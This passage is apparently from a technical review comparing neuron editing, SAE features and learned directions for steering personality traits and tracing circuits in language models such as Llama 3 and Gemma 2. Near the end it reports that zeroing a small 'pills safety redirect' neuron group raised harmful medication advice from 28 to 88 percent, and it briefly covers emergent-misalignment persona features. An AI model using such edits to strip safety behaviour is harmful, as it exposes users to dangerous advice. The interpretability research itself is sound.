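NPTI matched the detailed prompt on average and came close to fine-tuning. It did better than both on neuroticism (9.92) and worse than both on openness (8.50). Five people ranked answers from five of these methods, and they rated NPTI, the detailed prompt and fine-tuning almost equally, with average ranks of 2.27, 2.32 and 2.37. Results also varied by model, as NPTI beat both kinds of prompt on all five traits in Qwen2.5 7B, but a single-adjective prompt worked better than NPTI for agreeableness and conscientiousness in Mistral 7B.

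In one ablation, Deng and colleagues lowered the 10 percent threshold for agreeableness, so the edit changed more neurons. The trait score rose, but fluency fell. In another, they removed the weighting f, and trait scores hardly changed but fluency fell for most traits. The weakly selective neurons seem to matter less for personality than for fluency, which is a reason not to edit them.

### Two measurements of the damage

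Deng and colleagues found little harm to general abilities. They tested the model on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and instruction following. GSM8K accuracy changed by +0.3 to −4.1 points and CommonsenseQA accuracy by +0.6 to −7.0, depending on which trait they raised or lowered. The largest drop came from raising neuroticism, which made the model sound anxious and unsure in its explanations. Raising conscientiousness improved every score slightly.

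Zheng and colleagues reran NPTI on the same model at the same strength and found much more harm. GSM8K accuracy fell by between 5 and 66 points. The largest gap between the two studies is for low openness:

| GSM8K accuracy | Unedited | Low openness |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 75.4 | 9.3 |

A gap this large on 1,319 questions can't be due to chance. The two groups must have differed in how they prompted the model, extracted its answers or applied the edit, but the papers don't show which.

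Lost knowledge probably does not explain the 66-point drop. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts, the same edit lowered accuracy by 11.5 points from 66.4, so the model could still recall most of what it knew. It may have lost the ability to carry out several steps in a row or stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

TriviaQA is the better measure of general knowledge, and its scores fell under every NPTI edit, by roughly 1.8 to 11.5 points and 5.8 on average. The paper also reports F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and so should never be lower than the exact-match score. But the unedited model has an F1 of 60.6 and an exact-match score of 66.4, so at least one of the two doesn't follow the usual definition.

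### Fewer neurons

Zheng and colleagues suspected that most of the neurons in an NPTI edit have nothing to do with personality. Their own method, DPN-LE, uses the full MLP activation h rather than the gate. They give the model 1,000 questions per trait, each with a high-end and a low-end description, and record h at the last token before the answer. For each neuron they compute the difference in average activation, s, and divide it by the pooled standard deviation to get an effect size known as Cohen's d:

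d = (average for the high end − average for the low end) / pooled standard deviation

The method keeps a neuron if its d is above 0.8 or below −0.8 and its s is in the largest 0.5 percent. It selects neurons only from layer 12 (counting from zero) upwards, where answers for the two ends of a trait begin to form separate clusters. This leaves about 1,400 neurons, 97 percent fewer than with NPTI. The method then edits each neuron in a fixed direction, using h* = h + γs to raise the trait and h* = h − γs to lower it.

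The test on the size of s almost entirely determines which neurons are selected. In layer 12, an average of 29 percent of neurons passed the test on d, so changing the personality in the prompt affects a large part of the layer. In the two cases that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the test on d removed only 1 to 4 percent of the neurons that had already passed the test on s.

They describe the remaining neurons as personality-specific, but the selection only compares one end of a trait with the other. A neuron that helps recall facts and is also more active in an anxious persona would pass both tests. Excluding it would require recording activations on trivia and mathematics too. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning as future work.

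The benchmark results, averaged over all five traits and both directions, are mixed. The weighted version of DPN-LE pushes neurons less strongly when their d is smaller.

| Edit | Trait score | GSM8K | HotpotQA (F1) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, strength 1.4 | 9.43 | −28.4 | −1.9 | −5.8 |
| DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | 8.02 | −7.7 | −2.9 | −7.2 |
| DPN-LE weighted, strength 0.8 | 7.84 | −6.5 | −2.2 | −4.9 |

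DPN-LE lowered GSM8K accuracy much less than NPTI did, but it also shifted the traits less, moving them 2.0 points from the neutral score of 6 compared with NPTI's 3.4. It still lost more accuracy than NPTI on TriviaQA, and its weighted version lost only slightly less. Changing 97 percent fewer neurons therefore didn't clearly reduce the damage to factual knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues also report a trait score of 9.11 for DPN-LE, but they chose strengths of up to 1.5 separately for each trait and direction to get it. Fluency averaged 9.08 at those settings, and they give no benchmark scores for them. When they used a strength of 1.5 for both directions of extraversion, fluency fell to 2.67, where the lowest possible score is 2. At a fixed strength of 1.0, using 3 percent of neurons instead of 0.5 percent raised the trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68 and cut fluency from 9.33 to 7.78.

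Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* is an exploratory survey that pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked "Who are you?" In 3.9 percent of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The pushes were about as large as the whole residual stream, the survey used only one prompt, and a language model wrote the labels, which nobody has checked. The survey may be useful for finding candidate neurons, but it doesn't measure traits or knowledge.

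### One SAE feature per trait

For each trait, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for a single SAE feature that could shift it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They generated 500 pairs of sentences per trait. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one gives a reaction from the high end of the trait and the other a reaction from the low end. They kept features that were active in many more sentences of one kind than the other, then steered the model with each of these features and checked whether the model's answers changed as expected.

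In this second test, a panel of three psychologists reviewed 723 candidates and accepted 138, or 19 percent. One rejected feature was active in 88 percent of the conscientious sentences and 10 percent of the others, yet steering with it hardly changed what the model wrote. A language model that judged the same candidates accepted 286, including only 103 of the panel's 138, so automatic validation would have let through 183 features that the panel rejected.

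The edit adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the residual stream:

x* = x + α × (the feature's maximum activation) × d

With α at ±5, the steering strength is five times the feature's largest activation in training, well outside its normal range. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test. The scores below are the percentage of valid answers that indicate a high level of the trait, first when steering up and then when steering down. CAA (contrastive activation addition) steers with the average difference between activations on contrasting examples.

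| Trait | Unedited | One SAE feature | CAA | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71 | 78 / 63 | 81 / 42 | 76 / 61 |
| Conscientiousness | 87 | 90 / 83 | 72 / 76 | 86 / 82 |
| Extraversion | 45 | 66 / 40 | 30 / 14 | 57 / 21 |
| Neuroticism | 21 | 44 / 10 | 93 / 13 | 22 / 13 |
| Openness | 52 | 54 / 52 | 61 / 35 | 62 / 40 |

The SAE features always moved the score in the intended direction. The average gap between the scores when pushing a trait up and pushing it down was 17 points, the same as for the prompt. But the gap ranged from 34 points for neuroticism to under 3 for openness, which is too small to count as control of openness.

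In the conscientious sentences, 86 percent of the conscientiousness feature's strongest activations were on full stops, so a person who saw only the tokens it fires on would not have picked it. But it was active in 349 of 500 reworded conscientious sentences and only 20 of the careless ones, so it responds to more than punctuation. The model may collect information about a sentence at its end, and the feature may detect it there.

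Zhang and colleagues say that the effect on the model's basic performance was almost negligible, because 94 to 99 percent of answers remained valid, compared with 96 to 98 percent before. An answer counted as valid if it followed the instructions and made sense. A model could forget many facts and still give valid answers, so this test does not measure knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues did test social skills, which changed along with the traits. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill from 45 to 52 percent but lowered goal regulation from 39 to 29 and attention to detail from 50 to 41. Raising neuroticism lowered the capacity for trust from 61 to 46. They see these changes as a strength because similar trade-offs appear in studies of people. But for someone who wants only a livelier tone, the loss of attention to detail is a side effect. The same dispute arises over whether an edit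 that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia.

Some of these shifts also rest on very little data. The scores for organisational skill are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the task had 11 questions. If so, the fall from 55 to 45 percent under agreeableness steering is a difference of one answer.

### Several features per trait

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, used the same model but combined several features from one SAE at layer 19. They generated 12,000 Facebook-style status updates with varying levels of each trait and averaged the model's activations separately for texts high and low in each trait. They then passed each average through the SAE encoder and ranked features by the difference between the two outputs.

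Encoding an average can hide useful features. Suppose a feature's value before ReLU is 3 on one extraverted text in ten and −1 on the other nine. The average is −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature seems never to be active. Applying ReLU to each text's value before averaging gives 0.3.

To choose the number of features and the strength of the push, Courtis and Hu searched for the settings that maximised

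trait similarity − 0.5 × relative loss of MMLU accuracy

where trait similarity compares the model's text with reference texts for the trait. The best settings used 13 features for extraversion and 39 for conscientiousness. This is the only one of the SAE studies here that takes general knowledge into account when choosing an edit, but it doesn't report the MMLU scores. The formula doesn't guarantee that they stayed high, since a 10 percent relative loss would be acceptable in exchange for a gain of more than 0.05 in similarity.

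Judges compared steered and unsteered texts and said which showed more of the trait. The figures are the percentage of cases in which they were right with high confidence:

| Trait | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94 | 98 |
| Neuroticism | 92 | 95 |
| Agreeableness | 78 | 58 |
| Extraversion | 74 | 65 |
| Openness | 50 | 30 |

Openness was the hardest trait, as it was for NPTI and for the single features. Steering it down made the text more similar to the high-openness references than steering it up did. Courtis and Hu suggest that language models may already write with so much openness that steering can add little. They also warn that similarity scores can fail to distinguish showing a trait from discussing it, as in a post about a creative hobby. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. For neuroticism, this happened when they raised the strength of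 the trait-enhancing features from 20 to 30.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, argued that no single SAE feature defines a trait such as agreeableness. They used SAE features for background factors such as wealth and education, and directions derived from contrasting prompts for trait-like qualities such as assertiveness. The later results are compatible with this view, since a single feature can strengthen or weaken a trait without representing all of it.

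Some features capture a whole persona instead of a Big Five trait. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave much more widely. They found features for misaligned personas in GPT-4o, and steering with a toxic-persona feature could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The study shows that an SAE can reveal a concept nobody had labelled in advance, but it doesn't show how well a feature separates one ordinary trait from another.

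### Directions from contrasting examples

Persona vectors, which researchers working with Anthropic introduced in 2025, are the best-known supervised alternative. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automatic process then generates two groups of responses, and the vector is the difference between their average activations at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Adding it during fine-tuning can also prevent an unwanted change, because the model no longer has to move in the vector's direction to fit the training data.

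In the TRAIT table, CAA, a closely related method, moved agreeableness and openness much further than the SAE features did, with at least 94 percent of answers valid. But it lowered extraversion and conscientiousness even when it was meant to raise them, and when it steered neuroticism, only 14 to 28 percent of answers were valid. In one failure, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck.

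However, the comparison put CAA at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues applied it at the layers where they had found their SAE features, whereas a persona vector is applied at the layer where it works best. They also tested their features by steering before choosing them, but tried CAA at only one strength in each direction. Weaker steering might have avoided the collapse.

Other work suggests that the place and strength of the edit matter a great deal. *The Steerable Self* compared supervised interventions in small Llama models and found that adding a direction worked most consistently, raising judges' scores by about 25 percent at the best layer. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* looks for personas in subsets of the model's weights. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of coherence to editing the residual stream,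 where an edit affects everything that earlier layers have written. They propose steering three attention heads instead. If they are right, residual-stream SAE features have the same weakness as CAA, and neurons might have less of it because each adds to the stream only along its own output vector.

### Overlap between traits

An edit for extraversion should not change the other four traits, or should at least change them no more than a prompt for extraversion does. None of these studies reports how all five traits change when someone edits one. Courtis and Hu expect some spillover and leave measuring it to future work. When Zhang and colleagues raised extraversion, their social-skill results showed drops in goal regulation and attention to detail. This may be a sign of spillover, since both are close to what psychologists mean by conscientiousness.

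NPTI's neuron sets are so large that some overlap between traits is almost unavoidable. Openness has about 60,000 neurons and extraversion about 52,000. If each set were a random sample of the model's neurons, the two would share about 6,800, while two DPN-LE sets would share about seven. The real overlap is probably larger for both methods, because many neurons may respond to any description of a personality. Anyone with the lists could count the shared neurons without running a new experiment.

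Research on emotions gives an idea of what to expect from SAE features. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) identified features that cause seven Gemma and Llama models to recognise six emotions. They measured the overlap between two emotions by dividing the number of features they share by the number that belong to either. Anger and disgust overlapped most, at 0.12, which is about the score for two sets of ten features with two in common (0.11). The anger and disgust features were more closely linked in when they were active, as their average strengths correlated at 0.48 across texts.

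Ablating the disgust features might therefore remove few anger features, but texts that activate one set often activate the other too. The overlap of 0.12 also probably understates how much the two emotions share, because before comparing the sets, the researchers removed features that affected all emotions about equally.

Deng and colleagues show, in one example, that traits can be combined. When they edited the neurons for extraversion and neuroticism together, the model answered the question about the influential stranger with both excitement and worry. When they prompted the model for the same combination, they read its answer as mostly extraverted. The example doesn't show that editing neurons can change one trait alone.

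### What a deciding experiment would need

The table brings together the main edits and shows which measurements are missing.

| Edit | Model | Units changed | Effect on the trait | Other traits | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | Llama 3 8B Instruct | About 43,000 neurons (gates only) | 9.43, where no effect is 6 and the maximum is 10 | Not reported | CommonsenseQA +0.6 to −7.0; TriviaQA −1.8 to −11.5 in the rerun |
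| DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | About 1,400 neurons | 8.02 on the same scale | Not reported | TriviaQA −1.2 to −13.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 SAE feature | 3 to 34 points between up and down on TRAIT | Not reported | Not reported |
| CAA, in the same study | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 supervised direction | 39 points for agreeableness; collapse for neuroticism | Not reported | Not reported |
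| Courtis and Hu | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 SAE features for extraversion, 39 for conscientiousness | Language-model judges right with high confidence in 50 to 94 percent of cases | Not reported | MMLU used for tuning; scores not reported |

No published study seems to have compared neurons and SAE features on the same model and the same traits. Gemma 2 9B would be a good model for this comparison because Deng and colleagues have already tested NPTI on its instruction-tuned version, and public SAEs exist for it. Researchers would use the same rule to choose features and neurons from the same MLP layers, adjust each edit until it reached the same trait score, such as 8 out of 10, and then measure the damage.

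That measurement should include the other four traits, a test of facts such as TriviaQA, and a test of reasoning such as GSM8K. For GSM8K, someone should check by hand whether answers marked wrong are incorrect or just in an unexpected format, because the two NPTI results conflict on how the edit affects mathematics. An equally large push on randomly chosen units would show how much damage comes from pushing any units at all.

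The unedited model should also take every test with a personality prompt. Suppose that at a trait score of 8, TriviaQA accuracy falls by 2 points with the prompt, 2 points with the SAE features and 6 points with the neurons. The loss with the features would then be no greater than the loss from playing the role, while about 4 points of the loss with the neurons would be damage from the edit.

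## Which method explains a behaviour with fewer units?

The personality edits changed anywhere from one SAE feature to about 43,000 neurons. Editing fewer units should usually cause fewer side effects, so it is useful to know how few of each kind can explain a behaviour. In 2024, it seemed to take far fewer SAE features than neurons. A 2026 comparison that used MLP hidden units and a better way of ranking them found that the numbers needed were about equal. Neither result shows that the units are used only for that behaviour.

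### What a circuit is and how researchers score one

A circuit is a small set of a model's units, and the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. Researchers usually count a unit separately at each token position, so a neuron that matters at both the "secretaries" and "cars" tokens counts twice.

The standard test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. To test a circuit C, researchers use mean ablation, which sets every unit outside C to its average value over the task's sentences while the rest of the model runs normally. They then compute

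faithfulness = (m with only C − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

completeness = (m with all but C − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

where "none" means that every candidate unit is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness is good, despite the name.

Suppose m is 4.2 for the full model and 0.2 with every unit ablated. If m is 3.8 with every unit outside the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If m is 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 1/4 = 0.25.

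Completeness is more useful than faithfulness for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. If either of two neurons can supply the whole signal, a circuit containing just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But ablating that neuron changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, so completeness is also 1.

Mean ablation also makes circuits smaller, because a neuron that is equally active on every sentence in the task keeps its usual value when ablated. The circuit therefore needs only the units whose activations vary between the task's sentences. It can leave out neurons that represent that the text is English, or that a verb should come next, even though these may be essential to the task.

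### The early result in favour of features

Marks and colleagues compared feature circuits with neuron circuits in Pythia-70M on four kinds of sentence. Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, but the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

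As in their experiment with biographies, these "neurons" were coordinates of layer outputs and the residual stream, not hidden units inside the MLP layers.

The feature circuits could also include SAE errors, each counted as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they repeated the test without the errors. Leaving out the errors from MLP and attention SAEs did limited harm, but leaving out those from residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

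Results also vary between tasks, which the average doesn't show. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### The same test with MLP hidden units

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four tasks, they chose units by attribution on 300 sentence pairs and scored circuits of many sizes on 40 new pairs. The candidate units included MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual coordinates, as well as features from the Llama Scope SAEs, which cover all of these except MLP activations.

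Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. The layer's structure helps explain why. A neuron adds its activation h times its output weight vector w to the layer's output, and in this model w has 4,096 entries. Keeping this contribution takes one unit if we count activations, but could take thousands if we count outputs.

Most of the features' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with the wrong neurons. Neuron circuits still needed somewhat more units than feature circuits, and this gap depended on the attribution method.

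### Integrated gradients and RelP

The plain gradient can be a very poor estimate of how much m would change if a unit took its value from the other sentence. Suppose m rises by 2 as h goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. If h is 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", the gradient at 4 is zero, so the neuron's estimated effect is zero, even though moving h from 4 to 0 would lower m by 2.

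Integrated gradients deals with this by sampling the gradient along the way:

1. Record the neuron's activations h and h′ on the two sentences.
2. Run the model on the original sentence with the neuron set one tenth of the way from h′ to h, and compute the gradient of m.
3. Repeat at two tenths, three tenths and so on up to h.
4. Average the ten gradients and multiply by h − h′.

In the example, the gradient is 2 at the first two steps (0.4 and 0.8) and zero at the other eight. The average is 0.4, so the attribution is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which is much closer to 2. More steps would bring it closer still, but each needs another backward pass, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

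RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass:

1. Run the model normally and record the values it computes.
2. For the gradient calculation only, hold three things at their recorded values: the fraction by which SiLU multiplies the gate reading, the scale factor in each normalisation step, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token position takes from the others.
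3. Halve the gradient wherever an MLP layer multiplies its two readings together.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by h − h′.

A gate reading of −3 illustrates the second step. SiLU turns it into −0.14. The ordinary gradient at that point is −0.09, and multiplying it by −3 gives +0.26, which is too large and has the wrong sign. RelP instead multiplies −3 by the recorded fraction, 0.047, and gets −0.14, which matches SiLU's output.

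The third step halves the credit to prevent double counting. A neuron with a gate reading of 3 and another reading of 2 has an activation of 5.7. Tracing credit back through the gate gives 5.7, and tracing it through the other reading gives 5.7 again, so the total is twice what it should be. Without halving, credit that passed through five MLP layers would be 32 times too large.

*RelP* (2025) compared these estimates with the measured effects of replacing activations in eight models. The estimates were more accurate than plain gradients, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. However, because they hold the attention weights constant, they leave out a neuron's effect on which tokens the model attends to.

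### Why the ranking changes the verdict

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This model has about 2.3 million neuron positions for a five-token sentence, so the circuit used fewer than one in 10,000. RelP improved results only slightly for SAEs trained on MLP outputs and not at all for residual-stream SAEs, and the gap between neurons and SAE features closed.

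Both tests used the same neurons and differed only in how they ranked them. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons. A perfect ranking puts them in the first 100 places, but a noisy one might scatter them over the first 1,000, and the circuit would then need 1,000 neurons to include them all. The size of a circuit therefore depends on the quality of the ranking as well as on the units.

Arora and colleagues used RelP only to choose the neurons and then scored the circuits on the original model, so RelP didn't make neurons look better than they are. A poor ranking can make a circuit larger than necessary, but no ranking can make 200 neurons score well if the behaviour needs 1,000. Feature circuits might also shrink with a ranking method better suited to them, so the evidence supports a tie between neurons and features.

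The result also held in other settings, with some variation. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons came close to SAE features, and a wider SAE dictionary made little difference. When Arora and colleagues ranked units using single sentences instead of pairs, neurons gave the smallest circuits. This matters in practice because a sentence often has no natural counterpart to pair it with.

A much smaller test, *do we need sparsity afterall*, took about 20 hours of work on Gemma 2 2B. It reports that neurons with large effects on the output often had interpretable patterns across prompts, and that these patterns were not visible when all neurons were included. This fits the idea that a good ranking of neurons can partly replace a learned dictionary, but the test is too small to be strong evidence.

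Two hundred neurons still don't fully explain how the model chooses a verb. The attention layers ran normally while the researchers ablated neurons, so attention may account for much of the choice. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that subject-verb agreement depended mainly on one attention head, which adds a signal for the subject's number to the residual stream, and that a small set of neurons in the last MLP layers then responds to this signal.

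The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness. A researcher could ablate the neurons without knowing how they interact, but could hardly read through that many connections to understand the computation.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Agreement involves a choice between two verb forms. To study a behaviour with intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had already studied this question using cross-layer transcoders, learned replacements for a model's MLP layers that *Circuit Tracing* introduced.

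Arora and colleagues used RelP to attribute the combined score of the model's five likeliest next tokens. They kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the total, which gave 257 neurons. They then chose 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

- "capital", with six neurons
- "state", with six
- "Dallas", with two
- "Texas", with two
- "say a capital", with four
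- "say Austin", with three

Steering each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that matched their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model answer with the capital of a different state.

Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. The model may not need those neurons, since "Dallas" already points to Texas and "capital" to the kind of answer required, or other neurons may carry the same information. Either way, a neuron can have a high attribution score and a relevant description without being useful to steer.

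Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in the "say a capital" group to between 0 and 2 times its normal value on 50 similar questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These results show that small groups of neurons can control steps in the model's reasoning. The researchers left out the other 234 neurons because their descriptions were less clear, not because they had no effect, so the results don't show that 23 neurons are enough to explain the answer. The study also reproduced the earlier analysis without comparing circuit sizes on the same model, so it doesn't show that explaining this behaviour takes fewer neurons than transcoder units.

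### Do these neurons serve only the task?

A circuit can be small because each of its neurons does one specific thing, or because a few general neurons happen to matter on a narrow set of prompts. Researchers can't use faithfulness and completeness scores to tell which is true, because they compute both only on sentences from the task.

Some neurons in Arora and colleagues' data clearly have wider roles. They removed 12 neurons from the state-capital circuits by hand because these appeared in every data set and at many token positions. In the "Dallas" group, one neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Ablating these groups to make the model forget the capital of Texas would probably affect other behaviours too.

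One neuron in the agreement circuits has negative activations on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. An edit could perhaps affect one without the other by changing only the positive or only the negative activations. That would not help where two languages share a mechanism. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found highly consistent agreement circuits for English and Spanish, so an edit aimed at English agreement could easily damage Spanish agreement.

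Addition is a good example because the task seems so narrow. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of a sum, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. One neuron accounted for an average of 1.7 percent of the output score when the answer ended in 7, and almost none otherwise. Although this neuron looks specific to sums ending in 7 within this data set, its automatically generated description is about years in discussions of US presidents and historical timelines, including years that end in 7. Ablating it to disrupt arithmetic might therefore also disrupt the model's handling of dates.

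A circuit traced on a single prompt may not generalise to others. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature in a later layer. On other prompts, a feature for English surnames might activate the same later feature, or the Polish surname feature might be active without activating it. Tracing the circuit on one prompt can't show which of these is true.

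The same objections apply to SAE features. A small feature circuit for agreement is no better evidence than a small neuron circuit that its components do nothing else. One could test this directly by ablating each kind of circuit until performance on agreement fell by the same amount, then comparing the loss on ordinary text and the accuracy on other grammar tasks. Arora and colleagues measured only how well each circuit accounted for agreement.

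### Describing groups of neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. They also say their code is inefficient, though it avoids loading SAEs into memory.

A follow-up by the same team, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automates the grouping and the descriptions. It represents each neuron by two lists of numbers for each prompt. One shows how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. The method compares two neurons on both lists, giving similarities a and b, replaces negative values with zero, and combines them as

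similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons respond to the same words (a = 0.9) but have opposite effects on the output (b = −0.8), their similarity is zero. This matters for steering because their effects would cancel out if they were in the same group. A standard clustering algorithm then forms the groups, but a person chooses how many.

Language models write up to 20 descriptions of what activates each group and what the group promotes, and the pipeline keeps those that do best in simulation, the test already used for single neurons. On eight groups from the Texas circuit, the descriptions of what activates a group had an average correlation of 0.77 when the language model wrote them and 0.78 when a human expert did. For what a group promotes, the correlations were 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The language model had an advantage in the second comparison because it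 also made the predictions and had 20 attempts.

The pipeline sorted the neurons for the state-capital questions into 64 groups without anyone choosing them by their descriptions. The researchers then set each group to zero. The table shows the percentage probability of the correct capital for three questions. For the last two, the figures for the unedited model are estimates based on groups whose removal had little effect.

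| Group set to zero | Austin | Sacramento | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | about 94 | about 34 |
| "Capital city first token" | at most 0.2 | at most 0.5 | at most 0.2 |
| The group for the city and its state | 52.7 | 89.1 | 5.5 |
| "State name bias" | 94.1 | 74.2 | 43.6 |

Zeroing the "capital city first token" group changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in the questions about Austin and Sacramento. In the Atlanta question, the unedited model's top answer was already "Georgia", at about 63 percent, and the edit raised this to 96.5 percent. The group therefore has a consistent role across questions, but it would be a poor target for changing one fact because removing it affects answers about the capitals of at least three states. The city-and-state groups are more specific, but their effects are uneven. Austin was still the most likely answer without the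 "Dallas Texas" group, and removing the group for Los Angeles and California had little effect. Other parts of the model must carry some of the same information.

ADAG also studied a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. The unedited model gave harmful advice in 28 percent of its responses. Zeroing 13 neurons, which the pipeline had grouped and labelled "pills safety redirect", raised this to 88 percent, but incoherent responses also rose from 5 to 21 percent.

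Zeroing another group, of 51 neurons, eliminated harmful advice with no incoherent responses. But the researchers think this group is responsible for following instructions in general, so removing it might also make the model worse at answering harmless requests.

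## Does either method beat a direction learned from labelled examples?

Researchers with labelled examples of a concept can learn a direction for it without using neurons or SAE features. Distributed alignment search does this for facts about cities, and persona vectors do it for personality traits. Directions learned from labels usually detect a concept better than SAE features or neurons do. In steering, results depend on how researchers learn the direction or choose the features, and neurons do about as well as trained methods. The evidence on removing hazardous knowledge is more limited, partly because many methods that seem to remove it only hide it.

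### Detecting a concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the hidden vector at the last token. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on this vector and trained the SAE probes on its SAE features, keeping the 16 or 128 whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

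Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already has ordinary probes. For each task, the researcher picks the probe that does best on validation data, and only then measures it on test data. If they instead tried many SAEs and reported the best test score, that score could be due to luck. Validation data would be misleading when labels are wrong or the text is of a new kind, so in those cases the study compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

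| Condition | Training data | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Slightly lower average; best on validation data in 14 of 113 tasks |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| New kinds of text | 8 tasks, tested on translations or altered names, for example | Worse than logistic regression |

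SAEs showed no advantage over ordinary probes even with few labelled examples, where they had the best chance of helping. If an SAE's dictionary already has a feature for the concept, a handful of labels should have been enough to find it, while an ordinary probe has to learn thousands of weights. With plenty of data, an SAE has little to offer because, as Peng and colleagues point out, its reconstruction contains less information than the original vector.

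A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it never fired on the French phrase. Ablating the feature would presumably leave the concept intact in French.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one data set. They gave the SAE probe each feature's highest activation over all tokens, and the ordinary probe each coordinate's highest value. This made the ordinary probe a weak baseline, because individual coordinates are arbitrary. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of data sets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when they pooled the SAE features over all tokens, then fell to 8.7 percent when they also gave the ordinary probes a sensible way to use all tokens.

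A more favourable result for SAEs came from a data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models voted on whether 1,000 of the sentences were grammatical, and the vote differed from the label for 25 percent of them. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. But the two methods were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

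*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so each was supposed to have a matching feature. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that contained it, and 72 ordinary responses from the Gemma model served as negative examples. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

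| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
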